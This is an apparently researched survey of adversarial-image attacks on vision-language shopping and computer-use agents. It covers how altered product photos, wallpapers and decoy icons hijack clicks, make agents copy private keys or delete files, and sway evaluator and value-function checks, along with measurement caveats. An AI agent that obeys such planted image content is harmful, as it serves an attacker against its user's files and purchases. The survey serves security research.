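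The lowest figures are hard to interpret, because a model choosing at random among four pictures would pick the altered one 25% of the time. The trend is clearer than any single figure and, as Wu and colleagues point out, suggests that phone apps, where one picture can fill much of the screen, may be more exposed than desktop sites.

### Components that check the agent's work

Some agents have a second component that checks the VLM's work and should catch a hijacked purchase. Wu and colleagues tested two such designs, both with GPT-4o and the open captioner. They gave the checking component either clean or adversarial captions, independently of what the VLM received.

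The first design adds an evaluator, a model that reads the record of a finished attempt and checks whether the agent did what the user asked. If the evaluator rejects the attempt, it writes a note on what went wrong, called a reflection, and the agent tries once more. The second design is tree search. The VLM proposes several actions, another model called the value function scores them, and the agent takes the highest-scoring one.

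| Components that received adversarial captions | ASR with an evaluator | ASR with tree search |
|---|---|---|
| VLM only, with no checking component | 31% | 31% |
| VLM only, with a clean checking component | 25% | 26% |
| VLM and checking component | 36% | 38% |
| Checking component only | 8% | 8% |

The edge weights show how an evaluator can raise the attack's success rate. On their first attempt, agents reached the attacker's goal in 31% of tasks. A clean evaluator accepted the hijacked attempt in 18% of tasks and sent the other hijacked attempts back. Second attempts added 7 percentage points, for a total of 25%. An evaluator with adversarial captions accepted the hijacked attempt in 21% of tasks. It also rejected some benign attempts and wrote reflections that pushed the agent towards the attacker's goal. Second attempts then added 15 points, for a total of 36%.

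Tree search fails in a similar way. The VLM might never choose the attacker's action by itself, but it may propose it among other actions, and a value function under attack can then give it the top score. This is why an attack on the value function alone succeeded in 8% of tasks.

These differences are small for a benchmark of this size. With 200 tasks, a rate of 31% has a margin of error of about 6 points. Comparing the same tasks under each condition is more precise, but the exact size of each effect is uncertain. Their direction is more credible, because it was the same for both designs and the researchers could see where the extra failures arose.

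A clean evaluator is also less likely in practice, because one that reads the same captions as the VLM receives the false caption without further effort from the attacker. To get the 25%, a developer would need to give the evaluator a description of the page from a source that the altered image does not affect.

### A staged shop with two open models

VWA-Adv used closed VLMs. In *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models*, Paredes La Torre (2026) built a small web shop to test agents based on two open VLMs, LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The agent received a short command such as "buy a sweater", then took screenshots and returned actions in a fixed format until it had bought something or run out of steps. One product photo in the shop had been altered within a perturbation budget of 16/255.

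The study compared three gradient attacks. PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM) both used the target model's own parameters and differed only in that BIM started from the unaltered photo and PGD from a randomly perturbed one. The third attack used four CLIP models as surrogates. It pushed the photo's embedding as far as possible from its original position, without the target description used by the CLIP attack in VWA-Adv. The study ran 630 trials of each attack per model.

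| Photo in the shop | Correct purchases, LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Correct purchases, Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.2% | 98.3% |
| Altered with BIM | 47.4% | 93.5% |
| Altered with PGD | 46.2% | 92.3% |
| Altered with CLIP surrogates | 33.1% | 84.5% |

Paredes La Torre defines the attack success rate as the share of trials in which the agent bought the attacker's product, and reports rates of 52.6%, 53.8% and 66.9% for LLaVA and 6.5%, 7.7% and 15.5% for Qwen. However, each figure equals 100% minus the rate of correct purchases, so the figures seem to include every mistake, even those the agent also makes on clean pages. The drop in correct purchases from the clean-page rate is a fairer measure, and it was 43 to 57 percentage points for LLaVA and 5 to 14 for Qwen.

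The agent's wrong purchase may also differ from the one the attacker wanted. In one of the study's two examples, the command was to buy pants and the altered photo showed a sweatshirt, but the agent clicked on a golf bag. In the other, the command was to buy a sweater, and the agent chose the altered sweatshirt over pants and a golf bag. It might well have made the same choice if the photo had not been altered. The study is therefore better evidence that an altered photo can disrupt a shopping agent than that a seller can use one to win sales.

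The CLIP attack did better against LLaVA than the two attacks with access to LLaVA's parameters, probably because its surrogates included a CLIP model of the same design as LLaVA-v1.5's image encoder. The attacker therefore had a close copy of a crucial part of the target. Qwen2.5-VL has a different image encoder, which may explain part of its greater resistance to this attack. The different encoder cannot explain the low success rates of BIM and PGD against Qwen, because those attacks used Qwen's own gradients.

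Those low rates could also mean that the attacks were weak. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, attacked several newer open models in a mock shop with five products. Their method alters one product photo so that the model concentrates its attention on it. They had full access to the models' parameters and used a perturbation limit of 8/255. On average, the agents chose the altered product in 83.7% of trials, against 20% with a clean photo. With Qwen3-VL, a successor to the Qwen2.5-VL model used in the staged shop, the rate was between 81% and 94%, depending on how the agent had to phrase its response. They did not test Qwen2.5-VL itself, but given their results, we can't safely assume that Qwen models in general resist altered photos.

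### How well the results hold in 2026

GPT-4V and GPT-4o have long been superseded, so the success rates on VWA-Adv describe older agents. Scores on the original VisualWebArena tasks have since risen. *WebChallenger* (2026) lists 26.7% for an agent with GPT-4o and 52.9% for one with GPT-5, though the two agents also ran on different software.

It is hard to say whether attack success rates would be higher or lower for newer models. Wu and colleagues found that agents that were better at the user's tasks also tended to be better at the attacker's, which suggests higher rates. But GPT-4o performed well on clean pages and had a low attack success rate. The researchers credit this to its training, and later models may have had more training of the same kind.

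No research group appears to have rerun the 200 tasks with altered images on 2026 models. Han and colleagues adapted the attack method to older open models and found success rates of 8.9% to 15.6%, counting only executed clicks. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reused 298 of the altered images to test tools that detect attacks, but did not run an agent.

The closest replication used text instead of images. In *AgentVigil*, Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025) split the VWA-Adv tasks that have a text version into two halves and tried the benchmark's own handwritten attack texts on four models. GPT-4o followed them in 36% of the tasks in the first half and 44% in the second, or 40% overall, the same as the original result. On the second half, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed them in 51% of tasks and Gemini 2 Flash in 50%, so these slightly newer models were no more resistant than GPT-4o.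 GPT-4o-mini's rate was 8% on one half and 29% on the other with the same attack texts, which shows how much a success rate can depend on the choice of tasks.

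## Experiments that score what the agent does

An altered image can change what an agent writes without changing what it does. For example, some agents click by writing a screen position as two numbers, often on a scale from 0 to 1,000, which their software turns into a click. Ran and Zhao (2026) point out in *MissClick* that changing one digit can move the click by 100 units or by a single unit, depending on the digit's place in the number. On a screen 1,920 pixels wide, changing 412 to 512 moves the click 192 pixels sideways, probably onto a different button. Changing 412 to 413 moves it about two pixels, and it will almost certainly land on the same button. A test that only compares text would count both changes as successful attacks.

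Ran and Zhao therefore built the place values into the loss. To make the click miss the correct button, they computed the average value of each digit under the model's probabilities, combined these averages into a position, and pushed that position away from the button. This works less well for steering the click to a particular button, because the average can be a digit the model won't write. If the model gives the digit 1 a probability of 48%, 8 a probability of 16% and 9 a probability of 36%, the average is 5, but the model will write 1. For these attacks, they raised the probability of each wanted digit directly, with more weight on the hundreds digit than on the ones digit.

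Under attack, two open models missed the correct element in 75% and 73% of tasks, including cases where the model gave no usable click position. The click landed in the attacker's chosen region in 45% and 63% of tasks, compared with 13% and 16% for the best earlier method. The attack altered the whole screenshot, which a seller cannot do, and the researchers checked where each click would land without running an agent through a task.

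An agent that picks a carpet by label has a similar problem because labels can change before it clicks. A sound test therefore has to score the agent's action.

### Product photos on 13 public websites

Han and colleagues tested an attack they call WebMirage on 2,250 tasks. Of these, 1,710 were on 13 public websites, including Amazon, Walmart, Airbnb and the care-services site Care.com, and the other 540 were in the sandbox shop from VisualWebArena. On the public sites they tested two agents, SeeAct and WebVoyager, each with the same five open VLMs. In the sandbox they used a sixth VLM and presented the candidate elements in two ways. The agents visited the real public sites, but a controlled browser replaced one picture with an altered version on the researchers' own machine, so other visitors never received it.

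An attack counted as a success only if the agent clicked on the attacker's listing in the browser. The researchers kept only tasks that the agent had completed with clean pictures and in which it had chosen a different listing. Each success is therefore a changed decision that can be clearly attributed to the altered picture. However, the success rate applies only to those tasks. If an agent completes 60 of 100 orders with clean photos and picks another seller's carpet in all 60, a 90% success rate means that the attack diverted 54 orders. Its effect on the other 40 is unknown.

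Han and colleagues first identified which positions on a page are interchangeable, so that they could prepare a photo for a page that changes. These "role slots" hold the same kind of item at nearly the same size, like the squares in a grid of carpets. The researchers labelled the kinds of item by hand, once per site. During optimisation, they moved the altered photo among these slots and updated its target label each time. The images around it were faces on profile pages, rooms and buildings on accommodation pages, and marketplace photos on retail pages.

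Han and colleagues computed the loss only on the tokens that the agent's code passes to the browser, which for SeeAct are the element's letter, the action and any text value. They also ran the attack with the full response as the target to measure how much the restriction helps.

| Agent | Full response: target tokens | Full response: wrong clicks | Command only: target tokens | Command only: wrong clicks |
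|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 59 | 74.5% | 16 | 90.0% |
| WebVoyager | 65 | 63.5% | 6 | 85.4% |
| Sandbox agent, elements listed as text | 125 | 70.8% | 8 | 96.2% |
| Sandbox agent, numbers drawn on the screenshot | 103 | 72.6% | 8 | 95.8% |

The command-only attack averaged 91.9%. The full-response runs reached the computing time limit before converging, so longer runs might narrow the gap.

Chameleon, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, averaged 17.4%, the highest of the earlier attacks that Han and colleagues adapted. Their changes put Chameleon at a disadvantage. It was designed to make the agent open a certain web address, a command that stays correct wherever the picture appears. Han and colleagues replaced the address with a fixed click command such as "Click [21]", which is wrong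 whenever the listing has a different number. They also halved the original perturbation budget.

They attribute Chameleon's low rate partly to the difficulty of fitting a full response. But their full-response version averaged 70.4%, so that difficulty can explain only a small part of the difference, and updating the label probably matters more.

### Where the altered photos worked less well

The rates in the table were measured with new user requests, but on page arrangements already used in the optimisation. On new arrangements, where the photo had moved or had different neighbours, SeeAct's rate fell by 1.6 to 4.8 percentage points on retail, accommodation and tutoring pages, depending on the model. On home-service pages, the rate started lower, at 69% to 80%, and fell by 5 to 8 points.

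Han and colleagues suggest that results were weaker on home-service pages because the pictures are smaller and because the requests often concern something a photo does not show, such as a babysitter's experience. They tested the effect of size on pages with four equally large pictures. The attack succeeded in 62.8% of trials when the altered picture filled 2% of the screenshot, 85.3% when it filled 5%, and 97.4% when it filled 10%.

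The budget had a similar effect. On retail tasks the average rate was 73.2% with a budget of 8/255, 93.8% with 16/255 and 98.9% with 32/255. Both results are consistent with an attack that adds up many small changes, since a smaller picture or a tighter budget reduces their total effect on the score. They also mean that a shop with small thumbnails is harder to attack than one with large photos, at least with this kind of attack.

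Rewording the request had less effect. The researchers had a language model rewrite each test request in 30 ways, such as "Get me an affordable guitar in a bright color", and the attack's average success rate fell from 94.1% to 89.8%. When the altered listing had nothing to do with the request, the agents chose it at only 1.8% to 3.0% of decision points. This makes the attack harder to notice, because a user who asked for a carpet and got the wrong one has less reason to be suspicious than a user who asked for a guitar and got a carpet.

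SeeAct also ran the tasks from the first request to the final purchase, booking or choice of provider. The attack succeeded in 86.9% of these runs, 3.1 percentage points below the rate for the click alone. In 265 runs the agent clicked on the attacker's listing but did not finish. A login page stopped 115 of them, a pop-up 84 and a loading error 41. In the other 25, the agent itself strayed from the task. The later steps therefore gave almost no protection, because an agent that had opened the attacker's listing hardly ever went back to compare it with the others.

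### From a text match to a changed computer

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, tried to use a picture on a web page to make a computer-use agent open a terminal (the window for typed system commands) and run a command that damages or exposes the user's files. This is harder than getting an agent to click on a shopping page.

They set 15 such goals, including copying a private login key, adding an unauthorised line to a configuration file, deleting a folder of course notes and stopping a VPN service. Each goal appeared on both their own GitHub project page and a local copy of the Chinese programming site CSDN. They combined each goal and page with four harmless user tasks, such as recording the installed Python version. This gave 120 cases, which they ran once on each of five open models, for 600 runs. The picture measured 700 by 500 pixels, far larger than a product thumbnail,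 and had a budget of about 32 steps.

They measured success at three stages:

1. The model's output contained the full target text. This happened in 507 of 600 cases, or 84.5%.
2. The agent's software recognised the output as the intended action, which happened in 282 cases, or 47.0%.
3. The final state of the machine showed the intended damage, such as a copied key or a missing folder. This happened in 122 cases, or 20.3%.

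The attack failed at the first stage in 93 cases, at the second in 225 and at the third in 160. So 84.5% of cases passed the first stage, 55.6% of those passed the second, and 43.3% of those went on to change the machine. Multiplying the three rates gives the final 20.3%.

Liu and colleagues measured the text hits offline, on saved screenshots, but measured the two later stages in live runs. The 225 lost cases therefore include both pictures that stopped working once a browser had rendered, cropped or compressed them and outputs in a form that the agent's software could not use. Because the losses have both causes, the 55.6% is not the share of malicious commands that such software accepts.

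Results also differed greatly between models.

| Model | Target text | Recognised action | Changed machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 final successes. The other four models together had 55 in 480 runs, or 11.5%, so the overall success rate depends heavily on which models were tested.

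A text score can be misleading. UI-TARS produced the target text in every case, which would make it the most vulnerable of the five models by that measure, but no attack on it changed the machine. This doesn't show that it is secure, because in live runs it often clicked in the wrong place or repeated the same action, and those errors may have prevented the damage. A more capable successor might carry out the attack. EvoCUA tended to keep inspecting the page without acting, Aguvis often wrote explanations or broken fragments of commands, and the two Qwen models sometimes went back to the user's task.

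In one run where the attack succeeded, the user asked for help installing the program tmux. The agent saw the picture, opened a terminal, copied the target file into the attacker's folder and then continued with the installation. A user who checked only whether the task was done would not have noticed that the file had been copied.

All four harmless tasks required the agent to open a terminal, which helped the attacker because the picture only had to change what the agent typed there. An agent booking a hotel room would have no reason to open a terminal, and the 600 runs did not measure how often a picture could make it do so.

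### A whole program in one picture

Aichberger and colleagues set a harder goal, which was to use an image to make the model write a complete short program. One program (33 tokens) uses up the computer's memory, and the other (52 tokens) opens a pornographic website. The agent's software runs such code directly, without having to match a label with a listing.

The experiments tested the attack on agents using open Llama 3.2 models in Windows Agent Arena, an environment for agents that operate a Windows desktop. The adversarial image was part of either the desktop wallpaper or a post on the social network Bluesky, and took up about a seventh of the screen.

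The screen parser, which marks items with numbered boxes, can make this attack fail. A box drawn across the picture covers some of the altered pixels. If the alteration makes the parser detect a new button, the drawn boxes and the written list of items both change, so the model receives an input the attacker did not prepare for. The parser found 18 items on the desktop and 62 on the Bluesky page, so the Bluesky page has less free space.

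On the Bluesky page, Aichberger and colleagues could not choose where the post's picture went, so they would try different pictures until the parser drew no boxes on one. During optimisation they checked repeatedly that no box had appeared inside the altered area, and would have returned to an earlier version if one had. None did, probably because the pixel changes were so small.

A picture optimised for one request on one screenshot worked every time with that pair. It worked 31% to 100% of the time with new requests on the same screenshot, but never on a new screenshot. The researchers then optimised each picture on 12 requests and 12 screenshots together, which took roughly 9 to 33 times as many steps, and tested it on 12 new requests and 12 new screenshots.

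The next table gives the results at two randomness settings. In the first, the model always picks the most likely next token, and in the second, it samples tokens according to their probabilities. The ranges cover the two programs and, in the first two rows, both the wallpaper and the post.

| Test of the broadly optimised pictures | Most likely token | Random draw |
|---|---|---|
| New requests and screenshots | 100% | 75–90% |
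| New requests and screenshots, different screen parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| New screenshots, after the agent had found its own way to Bluesky | 42–67% | 38–45% |

The test in the last row is closest to real use. The user asked for a summary of the latest posts, and the agent needed up to ten steps to open a browser and reach the site. By then its input also contained a record of its earlier actions. The attack still worked in a large share of trials, but the drop from 100% suggests that this record weakens it.

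An image optimised for three Llama models at once worked on all three at least 92% of the time. It failed on a fourth model from the same family, which was not used in the optimisation.

These scores measure text, because Aichberger and colleagues counted a success when the model's output matched the program exactly. The agent's software runs that output as code, so the text leads to action more directly than in AgentHijack. Even so, the second program has to open a browser, click at a set position and type an address, and it could fail if a window opens slowly or in another place.

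### Changing pages and whole-page attacks

The new screenshots in that study varied fairly little. The desktop icons moved but never covered the picture, and the Bluesky post was always first in the feed. Zhang and colleagues object that real pages change much more. When they searched for "Apple" twice on the Chinese shopping site JD.com, the same product appeared in a different place, next to different products.

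Chameleon uses a language model to turn the pages of six real sites, including Amazon, Taobao and Bilibili, into empty templates. It fills these with material from the live sites, more than 5,000 items per site on average, and varies the position of the altered picture. It also adds a term to the loss: the model's attention to the rest of the screen divided by its attention to the picture. Minimising this ratio draws the model's attention to the picture when the surroundings change.

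With pixel changes limited to 32/255, Chameleon made the model write the attacker's navigation command in 16.6% of trials on Qwen2-VL, 26.2% on UI-TARS, 32.6% on OS-Atlas and 50.1% on LLaVA-1.5. The rate also varied widely between sites, from 8.1% for UI-TARS on a music site to 76.6% for LLaVA on another. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt Aichberger and colleagues' attack for the same test, using 12 handmade screenshots per picture, and it averaged 5.8% to 11.1%. An attack that ignored the rest of the page succeeded slightly less often.

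Their scoring misses some successes because it required an exact match. If the model added "www" to the address, they counted a failure, even though a browser might well open the same site. The main tests did not involve a browser, but the researchers also let a UI-TARS agent operate a sealed-off copy of a music site, where the user had asked it to open the first recommended playlist. The agent did so when the picture was clean and went to the attacker's site when the picture was altered. This shows that the attack can work from start to finish, but one case can't establish how often it does.

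Success is much higher if the attacker controls the entire page. *EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025) assumed an attacker who runs the website or has broken into it. The attack, later renamed WebInject, made five open models output the exact click the attacker wanted in 96.3% to 97.5% of trials, on 712 real and generated pages. The attacker could alter far more pixels than a seller can and count on the rest of the page staying the same. Wang and colleagues accept that their assumption about the attacker may not fit a highly trusted site such as Amazon.

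Wang and colleagues also identified a problem that work on smaller pictures had overlooked. A computer adjusts a page's colours to suit its monitor, and the screenshot contains the adjusted colours. They trained a network to imitate this adjustment so that they could account for it when optimising the perturbation. When they instead computed a perturbation on the screenshot and added it to the page's original colours, the attack never worked. An altered image on a screen therefore does not always reach the model intact, although the wrong clicks in WebMirage show that it can survive display in an ordinary browser.

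### Why moving one patch broke the attack

Liu and colleagues tested their patch at nine positions, in a three-by-three grid around the position they had used in training. The output contained the target text in 11 of 12 trials at the original position and in none of the 96 trials at the other eight. On this evidence, a website could stop such attacks by shifting every picture slightly.

WebMirage reports nearly the opposite result. Han and colleagues tested 420 retail tasks, each with four suitable listings. The rate of clicks on the attacker's listing fell from 96.8% with no change of position to 85.6% in the test with three shifts, and to 80.0% when the neighbouring items changed as well.

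The difference in training is the most likely explanation. Liu and colleagues trained each patch for one fixed position per type of page. Han and colleagues moved their photo during training, so only a perturbation that tolerated movement could reach a low loss. A vision-language model usually divides a screenshot into small squares, and moving an image changes which of its pixels fall in the same square. A perturbation tuned to one arrangement may therefore not work in another.

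Chameleon is a more controlled comparison because Zhang and colleagues changed only the training pages. When they replaced the simulated pages with 100 hand-collected screenshots, the attack's average success rate fell from 32.6% to 16.7% on OS-Atlas and from 50.1% to 34.0% on LLaVA. The more varied simulated pages therefore raised the success rate by about 16 percentage points on both models.

Training may not explain the whole gap between AgentHijack and WebMirage. AgentHijack's terminal command is much longer than WebMirage's click command, and every extra token is another chance to fail. The movement in WebMirage was also easier to handle, because the photo jumped between a few similar slots in a grid, while AgentHijack's patch had to work at positions that matched nothing in its training. The different measures make the contrast stronger, because after the move AgentHijack failed even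 to produce the command's text, while WebMirage still got most of its actual clicks.

The patch that scored 0 in 96 had not been prepared for movement, so the result does not show that images on changing pages are harmless. Liu and colleagues did not retrain their image for several positions, so it is still unclear whether one image could tolerate movement and also produce a long terminal command. Chameleon's navigation commands are of intermediate difficulty, and its success rates also fall in the middle.

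### Access, models and delivery

In all these experiments, apart from a few transfer tests, the researchers had access to the parameters of the models they attacked. That is realistic when the victim runs a well-known open agent, since anyone can download the same model, but not for most commercial products. The WebMirage photos mostly failed on unrelated model families, so an attacker who guesses the wrong model will usually fail.

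Most of the models were also small, with between 4 and 13 billion parameters. The main exceptions were a 34-billion-parameter model in WebMirage and a 90-billion-parameter Llama in the work of Aichberger and colleagues. Some of the WebMirage models date from 2023 and 2024. None of these studies attacked a leading closed agent, and the spread of results in AgentHijack suggests that we can't reliably predict how one would behave from the results of other agents.

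No altered picture went through a real site's upload system either. Han and colleagues swapped their pictures in locally, Liu and colleagues used pages they controlled, and Zhang and colleagues built copies of real sites. This protected the public, but it skipped the compression and resizing that a shop may apply to a seller's photo. The researchers also made sure the agent would encounter the picture, whereas a real seller first has to get the carpet onto a results page that the agent opens.

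Aichberger and colleagues reply that an attacker does not need a high success rate. If agents become as popular as chatbots, with hundreds of millions of users, a picture that works one time in a million could still compromise hundreds of computers. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that failures are spread evenly across users. They say the agent must run on one of the models the picture was optimised for, so only people whose agents use those models should be counted. For a popular open model, that could still be a large group, and the attacker would need to post only one picture online, however many potential victims there were.

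## Models and products the attacker cannot inspect

The carpet seller can download an open agent and study it, but many shoppers use a company's product whose parameters are secret. For those shoppers, the seller has to compute the photo on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers to the product. How often it transfers depends largely on the intended effect. Perturbations that change what the picture appears to show often work on several companies' models, while those that make one model output a click command usually fail on unrelated models.

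### Click commands across open models

Han and colleagues optimised photos on one open model and then tested them, unchanged, on others. Some of these were other versions or close variants of the first model, which largely share its image encoder and preprocessing. The rest had a different architecture.

| Photo computed on | Tried on | Clicks on the attacker's listing | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
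| **Same lineage** | | | |
| CogVLM | CogAgent | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.5 | 92.5% | 90.1% |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 89.3% | 88.6% |
| Phi-3 Vision | Phi-3.5 Vision | 88.3% | 90.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VILA | 82.0% | 78.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | ShareGPT4V | 81.2% | 65.7% |
| **Different architecture** | | | |
| LLaVA-1.5 | OpenFlamingo | 23.8% | 70.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Mini-Gemini | 18.6% | 46.3% |
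| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-1.6 | 15% | 42.7% |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-1.5 | 4.5% | 31.6% |

The last column shows how far the altered photo lowered the loss for the attacker's command, whether or not the agent went on to click. The loss fell in every pairing, so even the photos that failed made the command more likely. On LLaVA-1.5, the photo from Phi-3 Vision raised the typical probability of each token the attacker wanted from about 28% to 41%, but this was rarely enough to change the click.

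The likelihood shift is a poor measure of how often a model will click the attacker's listing. The loss fell further on OpenFlamingo than on ShareGPT4V, yet OpenFlamingo chose the listing less than a third as often. With the altered photo, each token the attacker wanted had a typical probability of about 68% on OpenFlamingo and 83% on ShareGPT4V, a difference that matters more for longer commands.

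These results suggest that upgrading from one version of a model to the next gives a user little protection, and that a product built on a public model may have the same weakness. Even a seller who guesses the right model family may fail. The picture that Aichberger and colleagues optimised on three Llama models did not work on a fourth, though it had to make the model write a whole program instead of a short click command.

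### Descriptions from closed models

None of the models in the table is closed. Most of the evidence on closed models comes from an easier task, in which researchers submit one altered picture and ask the model to describe it.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) improves an earlier method called M-Attack. The attacker chooses a source photo and a target picture, then adjusts the source's pixels until several open image encoders give the two similar embeddings. At each step, M-Attack compares a random crop of the source with a random crop of the target, so that the perturbation captures the target's details as well as its overall appearance.

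The trouble with M-Attack is that successive steps pull in almost unrelated directions, even when two crops share most of their pixels, because a slight shift changes what falls into each square of the encoder's grid. Zhao and colleagues therefore average the gradient over several crops before each update. If σ² is the variance of the gradient from one crop, K the number of crops and ρ the average correlation between the crops' deviations from the mean gradient, then

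variance of the average ≤ σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρ · σ²

For example, with five crops and a correlation of 0.2, the variance is at most 36% of its single-crop value. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to one crop and keeps the direction that many crops share. The researchers also replaced the aggressive cropping of the target with milder changes and added a few similar pictures as extra targets, so that the goal varied less from step to step.

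Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, started from the problem that two models may rely on different parts of the same photo. They covered one region at a time, had an open VLM answer questions about each altered photo, and recorded which regions changed its answers most. The attack then concentrated the pixel changes in those regions. In one variant, VISTA-Proxy, the attacker never queries the closed model before the final test. In the other, the attacker probes the closed model itself, using 121 queries per image.

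Both studies used a budget of 16/255 and 100 pairs of pictures for their main results. The next table gives the results for VISTA-Proxy and the improved M-Attack. Neither method queried the closed model while computing the image.

| Closed model | Attack | Description judged close to the target | All target keywords present |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | VISTA-Proxy | 93% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | VISTA-Proxy | 81% | 16% |
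| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | VISTA-Proxy | 64% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Improved M-Attack | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Improved M-Attack | 61% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Improved M-Attack | 97% | 48% |

A language model scored the similarity of the descriptions on a scale from 0 to 1. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy counted 0.3 or more as a success, which is a low threshold, although human raters agreed with the verdict in 93.7% of 300 samples. The keyword column uses a stricter test, and its figures are much lower. With an altered picture, the description usually moves closer to the target scene but leaves out some of its main elements. That might be enough to pass off a black bag as a white one, but not as a particular brand and model.

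With 100 pairs, a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so differences of a few points mean little. For example, Zhao and colleagues' full attack on GPT-6 Astra scored 60% in their main comparison and 68% in the test where they removed its components one at a time.

The differences between model generations are far larger. The original M-Attack scored 96% on GPT-5 but 40% on the newer GPT-6 Astra, and 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but 85% on the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested the older models, and Zhao and colleagues tested the newer ones with different target pictures. The exact changes are therefore unreliable, but a company's next model may be more exposed than its last one.

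The success rate also depends on how the attacker prepares the image. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy left out the search for important regions, the success rate of the version that uses queries fell from 70% to 19% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 97% to 91% on GPT-5. A model that resists one attack may therefore be vulnerable to a better one. The budget is a firmer limit, since every transfer attack that Zhao and colleagues tried stayed weak on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol when the budget was 4 steps instead of 16.

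Letting the model reason before answering did little to stop the attacks. VISTA-Proxy scored 60% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking and 64% without it. OpenAI's o3 sometimes detected suspicious artefacts in images from the improved M-Attack, but its final answer still matched the attacker's target, and the attack succeeded in 98% of cases.

These tests favour the attacker because the model receives only the altered picture. On a shopping page, that picture is a thumbnail among others, next to a title and a price. In VWA-Adv, the CLIP attack did much worse on full pages than on single pictures. The 97% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 therefore doesn't measure the share of purchases a seller could divert. The attack should work best where the choice depends on appearance alone, such as when a shopper asks for a red carpet and no title mentions the colour.

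### Changing an answer or choosing it

Both of those studies required the description to match a target the attacker had picked. A looser test counts any change in the answer as a success. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) measured the difference between the two tests by scoring disruption, where the answer changes, separately from injection, where the attacker's chosen content appears in the answer.

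The researchers wrote seven target phrases, including a request for the user's card number, an advertisement and an invitation to visit a web address. They then prepared the images in two stages.

1. For each phrase, they computed an image that pushed a group of two, three or four open VLMs towards the phrase, whatever the user asked. An image like this does not look like a real photo.
2. A public tool turned each image into a perturbation within 16/255 and added it to seven ordinary photos and screenshots.

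This produced 147 altered pictures. Liu and Lao asked 15 harmless questions about each one and compared the answers with those for the clean picture, which gave 6,615 pairs of answers.

A simple comparison of wording showed that the answer changed in 66.4% of pairs. A language model judged the change substantial in 46.6%. Only 50 pairs (0.756%) contained any trace of the attacker's content, and only 2 (0.030%) contained the phrase itself or a close variant. Reporting 66.4% as the attack success rate would make the attack look about 88 times as effective as reporting 0.756%.

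BLIP-2 lowered the totals considerably because its answers did not change in any of its 2,205 pairs. It is an older model that compresses each picture heavily before passing it to its language model. For the other three models, the wording changed almost every time, but traces of the attacker's content appeared in only about 1.1% of pairs.

The few injections fitted what was in the picture. In one, the user asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B to extract the text from a screenshot of code, and the answer included the attacker's web address. In another, the phrase about a card number led DeepSeek-VL to describe a shipping bill as a payment receipt with an account number and a bank name. An invented number or address fits more easily into a description of a document than into one of a dog photo.

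Liu and Lao tested each picture on the same models they had used to compute it, so the low injection rate does not measure transfer. They suspect that the second stage loses most of the phrase, because the public tool can pass on a general theme but not exact words. WebMirage optimised its photos directly for a short command and caused the intended click in most trials, so the 0.030% rate is weak evidence of what a better attack could do.

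The paper describes calibrating its judge against a human labeller, but the labels came from Claude Opus 4.7, so this check is also weaker than it sounds. The only test on a closed model was a single upload to GPT-4o, which mentioned distortion in the picture, read the code correctly and did not give the address.

A high success rate on commercial models can also come from text used alongside the image. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Faceted Attack*, combined an altered image with adversarial text to get harmful answers past the safety measures of 17 VLMs, and reported success in 52.8% of cases on the nine commercial ones. The attacker is the user who types the text, so this figure does not measure what an image on a web page could do. The image budgets were 64/255 and 128/255, four and eight times the usual 16/255. With the larger budget, a mid-grey pixel can turn almost black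 or white. On six open models, the image without the adversarial text raised the average rate of harmful answers from 17.5% to about 60%. The researchers had computed the image using the image encoder from one of those six models.

### Visible decoys

An attacker who can add visible objects to a screen, such as pop-ups or decoy icons, may not need a surrogate model or a gradient. Unlike pixel perturbations, these objects work through their meaning and position. They are still a useful comparison because they show how easily an agent can be misled without any hidden signal.

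In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (ACL 2025), Zhang, Yu and Yang tested pop-ups on computer agents, which clicked on them 86% of the time on average. A person would usually recognise such a pop-up and close it.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, used subtler objects. They took 885 screenshots from phones, computers and websites, each with an instruction and a known correct button. They used a language model to generate descriptions of icons that might distract an agent, and positions for them. Software then found a matching real icon and pasted it onto the screenshot. The icon could not cover the correct button or look too much like it. If the agent still clicked correctly, the search kept the most promising version and added more icons, for up to five rounds of three attempts.

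The researchers ran this search against two open models and tested the resulting icons on others, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 missed the correct button in about 22% of cases, compared with about 3% with random icons, and clicked on a decoy in about 15%. GUI-Owl-7B, one of the two open models, missed the correct button in about 51% of cases.

Icons chosen against either open model worked about equally well, usually within one or two percentage points of each other. The WebMirage results show that pixel perturbations that target a click transfer far less evenly. This is probably because any model trained on screens will pick up the resemblance that makes an icon misleading, whereas a perturbation depends on the numerical details of particular encoders.

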